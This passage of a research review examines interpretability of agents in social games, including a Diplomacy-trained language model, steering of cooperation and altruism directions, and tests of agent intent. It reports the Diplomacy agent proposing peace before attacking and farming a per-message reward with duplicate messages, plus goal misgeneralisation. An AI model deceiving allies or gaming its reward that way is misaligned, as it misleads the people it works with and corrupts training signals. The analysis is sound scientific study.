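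In Clean Up, leakage may partly explain the link between agent 1's concepts of pollution and of the direction agent 4 was facing. If agent 1's estimate of that direction also contained information about pollution, overwriting either concept would have similar effects.

Grupen tested for leakage by replacing all his Clean Up agents' estimates with the true values, which removes any hidden information but keeps the labelled information. In 100 games with each of five random seeds, average reward was very slightly lower, and he concludes that there is a little leakage. But true values also correct the agents' mistakes, which should raise their reward. This gain could have partly offset a larger loss from removing hidden information.

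He also compared his policies with a version in which only the labels, and not the reward, shaped the concept layer. Training does not push that version to encode extra information in the layer, and it got about as much reward. This is reassuring, but it comes from the kitchen with two sets of tools, where agents can succeed without tracking each other at all.

Leakage is harder to rule out in the newer systems. Sun and colleagues represent each concept as a vector recomputed from the agent's hidden state. The probability that the concept is active is easy to read, but setting it to 1 does not limit what else the vector can encode. Training the concepts to reconstruct the observation also encourages the network to encode as much of it as possible in them.

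For Grupen's agents, a more precise test would replace one estimate at a time with its true value. If agent 1 kept following agent 4 to the empty part of the orchard when given only the true direction agent 4 was facing, the label would be accurate. If it stopped, its policy had been using other information in that estimate.

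## Language models trained to play Diplomacy

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and learned about co-players only by playing with them. A language model has already learned from text how people bargain, form alliances and break them before it plays its first game. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to play Diplomacy, a board game that involves all three, and looked for changes in its behaviour over training.

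### Allies who may attack

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player wins by holding 18 centres. In the "full-press" version, players negotiate freely before each round of moves, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once.

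All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied space needs support from another unit. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich, the attack fails because it is one against one. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the attack, it is two against one and France takes Munich. Italy has used its army's turn and gained nothing. It benefits only if France helps it later, and by then France may do better by attacking Italy.

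Because the number of centres is fixed, the seven players cannot all gain at once. Two players usually cooperate at the expense of a third, so a message full of words like "alliance" may be part of a plan to eliminate another player.

### From language model to policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. This makes it a policy in the same sense as for other agents, with the text it has received so far as the observation and the text it writes as the action. In Yan and colleagues' version of Diplomacy, the model writes messages and calls tools that look up the board, send messages to other players, save private diary entries, submit orders and end the phase.

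They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model, with a method called GRPO. The model plays a group of 16 games from the same starting conditions, and each game gets a total reward *R*. The advantage of game *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − average *R* of the group

If four games earned 4, 2, 0 and −2, the average would be 1 and the advantages 3, 1, −1 and −3. Training would make the text of the first two games more likely and that of the other two less likely. All the text in a game shares one advantage, so training can also reinforce phrases that just happened to occur in a good game.

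The model receives a reward of 1 for each supply centre it captures and loses 1 for each it gives up, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also receives 0.02 for every message it sends during movement phases, so 50 messages are worth as much as a captured centre. It receives small penalties for sending messages at other times and for badly formed tool calls. The reward does not directly depend on whether the model keeps or breaks its promises.

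Yan and colleagues did two training runs, each with 25 steps and 3,200 games. The model improved in only one of them.

### A second model reads the transcripts

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) in this study does not read the activations of Qwen, the model that played. It reads those of Gemma 3 27B, a different language model, as Gemma processes the transcripts of Qwen's games. For the main analysis, Yan and colleagues sampled 900 games from the successful run and proceeded as follows:

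1. Cut each transcript into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens and feed them to Gemma.
2. At each token, record up to 100 of the most active features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, which was already available for Gemma's layer 31.
3. Keep only the features that are active on text the agent wrote, leaving out instructions and replies from the game.
4. Summarise each feature's activity in a game by a single number: whether it was active at all, or its highest, average or total activation.
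5. Calculate how strongly that number correlates with the training step.

The method therefore describes Qwen's behaviour in fine detail but does not examine its activations. If two policies wrote the same text, Gemma's features would be the same for both, however much the policies' own activations differed. Even the weakest claim about a policy's internals, that it contains a certain piece of information, has to be inferred from what the policy wrote. Changing a feature in Gemma would not change Qwen's next move.

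This matters most when an agent lies. Suppose France offers to keep its armies out of Burgundy, sincerely in one game and as a trick in another. If the text up to that point is the same, Gemma's features cannot distinguish the two offers. The transcripts do include the model's written reasoning and its diary, where a planned betrayal may be obvious. But Gemma's features cannot reveal a plan that Qwen never puts into words, and finding such a plan would be a main reason to look inside the network.

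Using a second model to read the text also has advantages. It doesn't require access to the trained model's weights, and the second model stays the same throughout training. A rise in one of Gemma's features therefore reflects a change in the text, whereas the meaning of one of Qwen's own features might change as training changed Qwen's weights. Yan and colleagues call their approach "data-centric" and say it does not require analysing the trained model directly.

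### Napoleon and other hypotheses

Single features were often too narrow to be informative. Yan and colleagues had a language model describe each promising feature and rate how interesting it was from 1 to 5. They discarded features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the remaining features that were active in similar contexts and seemed to capture similar behaviour. They call this step Meta-Autointerp and the groups Meta-Features. Each group becomes a hypothesis about how the agent's behaviour changed.

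One Meta-Feature combines four features related to imperial language. One is active on references to Napoleon, and others are active on royal titles and words about empire. All four became more active over training, and the features for titles and empire rose sharply at step 13. Keyword counts and a separate measure of text similarity showed the same trend. The reward does not favour imperial language, but the way GRPO assigns credit could explain why such language spread if it happened to be common in games that went well.

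Other Meta-Features suggest that the agent increasingly issued ultimatums, proposed formal non-aggression pacts, offered explicit exchanges and divided the map into "my" territory and "yours". It also switched into other languages more often, produced more garbled text and made fewer tool errors. Yan and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have contributed to the odd language.

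About 60% of features correlated positively with the training step. This could be partly because the agent wrote more as training went on, since longer text gives every feature more opportunities to be active. Average activation largely avoids this problem, but the other three ways of summarising a feature do not.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues had language models summarise each game, then each batch of games, and then propose hypotheses from the batch summaries. These hypotheses were broader claims about strategy, for example that the agent attacked Germany more, took more risks in its opening moves and was eliminated early less often. Another was that it increasingly proposed peace just before attacking.

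### Testing the hypotheses

Three developers of the training environment first judged whether each hypothesis was helpful and whether they could easily apply it to new examples. The scores in the table are the shares of positive ratings. In a second test, three language models saw two 250-token samples, one from early and one from late in training, and had to say which came later, once without the hypothesis and once with it. The last column shows how many hypotheses made the answers significantly more accurate.

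| Source of hypotheses | Helpful | Easy to apply | Improved the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |

In the test of Meta-Features, the hypothesis about Napoleon and royal titles alone raised accuracy by 46.8 percentage points. But Yan and colleagues chose the samples in a way that made the test much too easy. For a behaviour said to increase, they took the late sample from a passage where the feature was active and picked the early sample at random.

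Suppose imperial language occurs in a constant 10% of passages throughout training. The late sample would still always contain it, and the early sample would contain it only one time in ten. A judge who believed the false hypothesis that imperial language becomes more common would pick the sample containing it and be right at least 90% of the time. The test therefore shows that the hypothesis describes the feature well, but only the correlations with training step are evidence that the behaviour increased.

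Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both samples at random, and the average improvement was about the same. It fell from 8.0 to 7.0 points for features and stayed at 8.3 for summaries. The best Meta-Features had far larger gains than these averages, but the comparison doesn't list Meta-Features separately.

They then gave a similar task to 32 people and collected 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. Some of the results were:

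| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with hypothesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to spheres of influence | Features | 100% | +52 points |
| More focus on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | Features | 83% | +35 |
| Deceptive diplomacy | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages | Features | 20% | −28 |
| Fewer problems submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

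Seven of the 12 hypotheses from features improved people's accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries. Several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language, so the hint could only mislead people on those pairs. The figures for individual hypotheses are very uncertain because each had only about 15 responses. Yan and colleagues designed the study to compare answers to identical pairs, but every change in the published table is the difference from the same baseline of 48%.

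The hypothesis about deception matters most for understanding betrayal, but neither the people nor the language models found it useful. A sample of 250 tokens will rarely contain both a promise and the order that breaks it, so the agent may still have become more deceptive. A researcher could check this without using any features, by counting in the game records how often the agent promised not to enter a territory and then ordered a unit into it.

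### Better prompts and rewarded chatter

Yan and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses describe effective play by giving ten of them, with examples from the transcripts, to a Qwen3 model that had not trained on the game. Playing as France, the model averaged a score of 43.65, which was 14.2% higher than its average of 38.20 without this advice.

The paper reports ten games in each condition and a *p*-value of 0.006. If the ± values are standard deviations, that *p*-value fits 20 games in each condition. With ten, *t* would be about 2.06 instead of the reported 2.91, and the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. The advice also included a focus on Germany and a willingness to take risks, two hypotheses that the paper elsewhere attributes to the summaries, so the gain can't be credited to the features alone. The example messages may also have helped, regardless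 of which hypotheses they illustrated.

The features were more clearly useful for finding faults in training. The successful and unsuccessful runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but a classifier using 20 features could distinguish their transcripts fairly well from step 6. Nearly all of its ability to do so came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase. The agent in the unsuccessful run never learned to use that tool.

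Another feature showed that the agent in the successful run had begun to send duplicate messages, each of which earned a reward of 0.02. It had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that exploiting a reward can lead an agent to take similar actions that earn no reward. The finding also matters for studying cooperation in these games, since an agent that sends its allies more and more messages may just be collecting the reward for messages.

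### Changing what a model gives

In studies of simpler economic games, researchers have intervened on the activations of the model that makes the decision. These models learned social behaviour from text and instruction tuning, not from playing the games for reward, and the researchers described the game to them in a prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous recipient who has no say. They told the model that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The model gave 49.1% of the sum on average when told it was generous, 22.1% when told it was selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt contained neither word.

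They used an SAE trained on Llama's activations to look for features that differed consistently between the two prompts, and checked them on eight variations with different wordings and sums. They kept 2,048 candidates, then replaced the values of selected features under one prompt with their values under the other. The group with the strongest effect contained features that were relatively more active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Giving these features their "selfish" values reduced the generous model's giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of unclassified features.

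For steering, they combined the differences into one direction for each layer:

**f** = Σ Δ*f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Here Δ*f*ᵢ is how much more active feature *i* was under the generous prompt, and **d**ᵢ is that feature's direction. With the neutral prompt, adding **f** (positive steering) moved the model's giving towards an equal split, and subtracting **f** (negative steering) moved it towards zero.

The same directions also changed behaviour in games the researchers had not used to find them. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, positive steering increased contributions and negative steering reduced them. In the trust game, an investor sends money that is multiplied before it reaches the recipient, who decides how much to return. The investor's average stake rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues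 also asked three reasoning questions with numerical answers to check for side effects, and steering hardly affected the responses.

These directions may represent a norm of fair division rather than altruism. Such a norm would fit the move towards equal splits in the dictator game. It would also fit the result in the ultimatum game, where a responder can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Positive steering raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas an altruistic responder would accept less. An investor who sends more money isn't necessarily altruistic either, because they may be hoping for a profit.

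### A weaker result for gender

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (first released as a preprint, *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, in 2025), also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a dictator game. The prompts gave the model a male or female persona and varied the persona's age, whether the model could take money as well as give it, and whether it would meet the recipient afterwards. Without steering, the model correctly answered a question checking its arithmetic in 571 of 1,000 trials. It gave half the money in 65% of those trials and nothing in the rest.

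To find a direction for gender, Ma subtracted the average activations for male personas from those for female personas and removed the parts that overlapped with the other variables. Ma then kept only the component along a "decision" direction *d*, the difference between activations when the model gave $10 and when it gave nothing. If *v* is the gender direction, the injected vector is a multiple of

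(⟨*v*, *d*⟩ / ‖*d*‖²) *d*

where ⟨*v*, *d*⟩ is the dot product. Ma tried 61 strengths in each of 31 layers, with 1,000 trials for each of the 1,891 combinations. The measure of success was not the average amount given but how much a female persona affected the chance of giving anything at all.

This effect was statistically significant in 320 combinations, and positive in 315 of them. In those 315, the odds of giving were roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as high for a female persona as for a male one. But the effect barely correlated with the injection's strength, and it usually stayed positive even when the injection should have reversed it. Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model.

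A simpler reason may be that, under the formula, the injected vector always points along *d*, towards giving or away from it, whatever *v* is. The method seems to add this vector for both personas, which should mainly change how much they both give rather than the gap between them.

The number of significant results is also close to the number expected if the injections had no effect. The unsteered model already had a small, non-significant positive coefficient of 0.21 for female personas. If the true value were 0.18, about one in six runs of this size would give a significant positive result by chance, which matches the observed 315 of 1,891.

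Side effects were limited. The model passed the arithmetic check slightly more often, in about 615 trials on average. In 284 of the 320 significant combinations, the effects of the other variables did not change significantly. When one did change, it was usually the effect of meeting the recipient afterwards.

### A direction tied to the word "Cooperate"

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the dictator game, a model's payoff also depends on its co-player's choice. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* uses the same payoffs as the example at the start. When asked for just a move, three larger models (32 to 72 billion parameters) cooperated in every round against copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost always defected.

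The study tracked the 8B model's choice through its 32 layers with a "logit lens", which converts an earlier layer's activations into output probabilities as if they came from the last layer. Defection was more likely up to layer 23. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the final layer. In Llama-3-70B, it was 0.82 at the final layer.

The researchers computed a steering direction from the difference in average layer 22 activations between contrasting prompts. In the standard pairs, one prompt describes a history of mutual defection and the other a history in which the opponent always cooperated. They then set the activations' component along this direction to different values at one layer and one position. As they raised the value, the model's choice moved steadily from certain defection to near-certain cooperation, and its text stayed fluent. They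 measured only the relative probabilities of the two action words.

This is strong control over a choice in a social dilemma, but it depends on vocabulary. The rise in the late layers survived when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled its payoffs, but disappeared when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, none of the models cooperated consistently in any dilemma. The direction seems to control a response to the word "Cooperate" rather than a general willingness to accept a loss for the benefit of both players.

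Labels of SAE features need the same caution. The prisoner's dilemma is usually told as a story about two suspects under interrogation, so a feature for deception might be active in any agent that reads the prompt, even one instructed always to cooperate. Comparing agents with different strategies on the same prompt, and then changing the story while keeping the payoffs, would help to distinguish features that reflect the agent's behaviour from those that reflect the subject of the text.

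Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered a model with an existing SAE feature instead of contrasting two kinds of prompt. Strengthening a feature for good-faith negotiation lowered the model's average probability of defecting by 28 percentage points in a variation of the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Steering can also change how a model justifies its choice. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered a model towards or away from altruism in the dictator game. With strong steering towards altruism, the model used the word "kind" an average of 1.1 times per response and "utility" 0.02 times. With strong steering away from altruism, it never used "kind" and used "utility" an average of 1.5 times. The explanations are not independent evidence of the model's motives, because the same intervention produced both the explanation and the choice.

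A feature for alliances or betrayal in the trained Diplomacy model could likewise have existed before the model played its first game. To find out what training added, researchers would have to run the same transcripts through Qwen before and after training and compare its own activations. They could also compare the activations for promises the agent later kept with those for similar promises it broke. If steering along the difference between kept and broken promises changed whether the agent kept its word, while its messages and tool use stayed the same, they would have found something in the policy that affects betrayal itself.

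## Why a network's internals do not settle its intent

If researchers found a direction in the Diplomacy model that controls whether it keeps its promises, they would know something about what causes betrayal, but not what purpose, if any, the betrayal serves. The model might break a promise to gain a supply centre or weaken a rival, or just because similar moves happened to occur in games that earned high rewards. Choosing between these explanations requires a definition of intent that an experiment can test.

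### A definition that can be tested

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

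In symbols, let *π* be the agent's policy, *π*′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The central condition is

*U*(*π*) ≤ *U*(*π*′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*)

where *U* is the agent's expected utility. *Y* must also be as small as possible, which keeps out side effects. It can contain several outcomes, because an agent may act for several reasons when no single one would be enough. Means count as well as final goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. In the same way, an agent can intend its co-player to cooperate purely as a means to its own reward.

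Researchers can rarely observe an agent's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds the best policy whenever an outcome is fixed and switches policies only to gain utility.

One application of the test is to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the far end kept running there even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of them, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for their running. Agents trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of them, so by this test they had intended to get it.

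A claim about intent therefore needs evidence about what the agent would do if the outcome were already certain, which activations recorded during normal play don't provide. The experimenter must also fix the outcome without changing anything else, which can be difficult. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The added sentence may have drawn attention to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful. Either explanation is more plausible than the one the test gives when applied naively, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

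### Different rewards, one policy

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 shows why the test is needed. Suppose an agent plays against tit for tat and its reward is its own payoff. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains 2 now, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round its co-player retaliates, and it gets 0 instead of 3. With discount factor *γ*, the defection pays only if 2 > 3*γ*. An agent that weights the next round by at least 2/3 therefore does best by always cooperating. (Defecting forever pays only if *γ* is below 1/2.)

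A second agent is rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating raises the sum from 5 to 6 if the co-player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the co-player defects, so this agent cooperates at any discount factor. Against tit for tat, both agents cooperate in every round. The second agent's reward in each round is then twice the first agent's, so even accurate value estimates would differ only in scale.

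Ward and colleagues' definition does distinguish the two agents. The table shows what each agent should do if one consequence of cooperating were certain to occur even if the agent defected in the current round.

| What is certain | Agent rewarded with its own payoff | Agent rewarded with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player will cooperate next round | Defects: 5 instead of 3 | Cooperates: 6 instead of 5 |
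| Co-player gets 3 this round | Cooperates: defecting still costs 3 next round | Defects: 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 6 |

(In the last cell, the agent loses only 1 from retaliation in the next round, because the sum is then 5 instead of 6.) The first agent cooperates so that its co-player will cooperate again, and the co-player's payoff is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. The second agent cooperates partly for the sake of the co-player's payoff.

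This ambiguity is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy, meaning that the same observed policy is optimal under each of a large set of reward functions. One of these is always a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

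In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that the problem is worse when the agent may make mistakes. They split a policy into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A cooperative policy could therefore come from an agent that wants a high total payoff and plans well, or from one that wants a low total payoff and always picks the worst action for that goal.

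Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity gives little reason to reject the second explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner makes the description hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. Observing an agent in enough different environments can reveal its reward up to scale if the agent is optimal, but may not if it has unknown flaws.

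Their argument is partly informal and concerns observers who know only the policy, whereas researchers who train a network know more. Leibo and colleagues' Gathering agents, for instance, are designed to pick the action with the highest estimated payoff, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst one. But an observer who knows this still can't tell whether a given agent is estimating its own payoff or the sum of all the agents' payoffs.

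### What training leaves open

An agent's behaviour may also be undetermined in situations that never arose in training. Take a policy with a single input *x*, which is 1 if the co-player cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected. The policy cooperates with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wx*))

where *b* is a bias and *w* a weight. Two such policies are:

| Policy | *b* | *w* | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
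|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | −3 | 6 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Unconditional | 3 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

If the co-player always cooperated in training, *x* was always 1 and only the sum *b* + *w* affected behaviour, which is 3 for both policies. Training cannot favour either policy, because when *x* is 1, each gradient step changes *b* and *w* by the same amount. The difference *b* − *w* therefore keeps its initial value, which is −9 for the first policy and 3 for the second. The resulting policy depends on the initial weights or on earlier training.

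The gap would be smaller against tit for tat. Each policy occasionally defects by chance and the co-player copies the defection, so the agent gets some training on how to respond to defection. The unconditional policy defects in only about one round in twenty. The reciprocal policy usually responds to a copied defection by defecting again, so in the long run it defects in about half of all rounds.

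Inspecting the weights is useful here because they show how each policy would respond to a defection that never happened in training, but they don't show the purpose of that response. An agent could use the reciprocal policy to protect its own payoff or to enforce a fair split. The unconditional policy might come from an agent trained to increase the sum of the payoffs, or from one that never learned to take its co-player's actions into account.

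The CoinRun agents are a real example of this problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes it as arising when a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in new environments.

Agents' behaviour in new situations does follow patterns, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and then trained most of them to find a second one. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agents reached first. Nothing in training had determined these choices, but when Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on some of the pairs,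 the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others.

Shape usually mattered more than colour to the agents, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If preferences also persist in social games, an agent trained first on its own payoff and later on the sum of payoffs might keep some of its earlier preference without showing it in its training games.

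*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in new environments from its behaviour alone, even assuming the agent acts on a model of the world. Internal evidence could in principle help where behaviour is not enough, but only if the methods that produce it are reliable.

### Artefacts of probes and ablations

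A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to compute something that the network doesn't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language network's activations. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

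| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The probe with a hidden layer did almost as well on random labels as on real ones, so its high score is weak evidence about the network. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. The same caution about probes with hidden layers applies to OpenAI Five's multi-layer predictors.

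A similar control would suit social games in which the same co-players appear repeatedly. A probe that predicts whether a co-player is about to defect may just be identifying each co-player and memorising how often that one defects. To check, a researcher could give each co-player a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels equally well.

Probes can also exploit timing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning would still work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. In a game,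 the equivalent would be to shuffle labels among moments at the same time step.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, pointing out that the best model for a task with random labels is a pure memoriser, so the task may have little in common with the real one. Low selectivity is therefore a warning about the probe and does not prove that the network lacks the information.

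Ablation can mislead in a different way, as the reciprocal policy shows. Setting its input *x* to zero cuts the probability of cooperation from 0.953 to 0.047. The agent is retaliating, because the network represents a defection as zero, but it looks as if the input produces cooperation and the agent has lost that ability. If the researcher instead sets *x* to its average in training, which is 1, the probability doesn't change and the input looks useless.

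In a larger network, setting several units to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs in play, so the agent's behaviour may reveal little about what those units normally do. Silencing random units, as Jiang and colleagues did, controls for how much activity the network loses but not for how unfamiliar the resulting state is. Replacing activations with values recorded in another real episode is safer. Even these values may conflict with the rest of the network's activity, so a researcher also needs to swap in values from an episode where the relevant fact is the same and check that behaviour hardly changes.

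### The same information for help and harm

Even a probe or ablation without such flaws shows only what information a network has or uses, and the same information can serve opposite goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly distinguishes concepts from attitudes. A person can believe, hope or fear that a team will win, and all three involve the same concepts. He argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its goals, which correspond to desires, and that finding the concepts it uses is not enough. A feature for "the co-player is about to cooperate" might be active both in an agent about to reciprocate and in one about to exploit the co-player.

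*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives an example with two mice looking for cheese. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decisions. In the cooperative version, both benefit if either finds it. In the competitive version, each tries to reach the cheese first. In both versions, a mouse can gain by watching the other. If one mouse moves away from the cheese in the competitive version, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. A probe that finds "the other mouse is moving left" in both mice would not show which version they are playing.

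Trained agents show the same overlap. Zhang and colleagues' chaser and explorer showed shared neural activity even though they were rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extortionate player has to track its co-player's moves as closely as a fair player does.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that different mechanisms can implement the same goal, so there may be no common internal sign of it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

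This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting points into two classes is far from what most people would call a goal. Raw weights are also a poor way to compare networks with hidden layers, since swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Comparing the networks' responses to the same inputs would have been a fairer test. Still, the result shows that researchers can't expect a goal to have the same internal form in every network.

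### Steering a maze-solving network

The best evidence that a network's internals can settle its intent comes from experiments that changed where an agent was heading. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

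About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and replaced their activations with values from other mazes. The most likely action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

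They then raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and moving the cheese itself was more effective, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

In many of the mazes in these experiments, the agent heads for the place where these channels represent the cheese. Researchers can use this to predict where it will go, even when they choose the place themselves. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, and it supports a limited conclusion that looking inside a network can sometimes reveal something about what its behaviour is aimed at.

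The maze result supports a narrower claim than "the agent wants cheese". In a maze, reaching a place is nearly the whole task, but in a social game, most of what matters happens after the agent arrives. Editing an agent's representation of its co-player's location would redirect the agent whether it was coming to help or to attack, so the edit would not reveal which it intended. Cao's failed injection shows that even redirecting an agent this way can be difficult when the edited information is about a partner.

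More recent work combines behavioural tests with probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. They decoded from its activations a rough map of the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map helps explain errors, because an agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing the right goal with wrong information about where it is.

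Arghal and colleagues also found behaviour that didn't fit the stated goal. When they added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The agent might have treated the key as a goal, or as a likely means to one, since keys usually open something. Researchers could use Ward and colleagues' test to help decide between these explanations, by giving the agent the key at the start and seeing whether it still goes to another one.

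### Tests that would support claims about intent

For social games, a natural first step is to train networks under different rewards that produce the same behaviour. An agent rewarded with its own payoff and one rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs would be suitable if their tit-for-tat co-player sometimes defected by mistake. Both agents still do best by always cooperating, as long as mistakes are rare and the agents value the future highly. But when the co-player defects by mistake, the first agent's reward is 0 and the second's is 5, so the two rewards are no longer proportional and the networks have something different to learn.

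Researchers could then feed all the networks the same histories and look for internal differences between the two groups. They would need many networks per group, since networks with the same reward also differ by chance, and they should test any difference on networks they did not use to find it. If only the value estimates differed, that would show which reward each network had learned to predict, but not what guides its actions.

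Testing the agents with new co-players and changed payoffs would show whether their behaviour differs in the way their rewards predict. The table adds a third agent, which always cooperates out of habit.

| Situation | Own payoff | Sum of payoffs | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Co-player always defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Co-player always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
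| Co-player always cooperates, and exploiting it pays 8 instead of 5 | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

These predictions assume that each agent recognises the new situation and adapts to it well. A trained network with fixed weights can respond to a new payoff only if it can observe the payoffs, and it may need experience of varied games to make use of them. If researchers let it continue training, they may find out what the agent learns from the new reward rather than what it was pursuing before. A change in the predicted direction is much better evidence than no change, because an agent that keeps cooperating might value the sum or might have failed to detect the new payoff.

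A researcher could make the test more direct by changing the agent's activations instead of the co-player's behaviour, so that the agent's internal forecast predicts that the co-player will cooperate in the next round whatever the agent does. If the agent then defects, it had probably been cooperating to secure the co-player's cooperation. If it keeps cooperating, the result means little unless the researcher has shown in other situations that the policy relies on the forecast.

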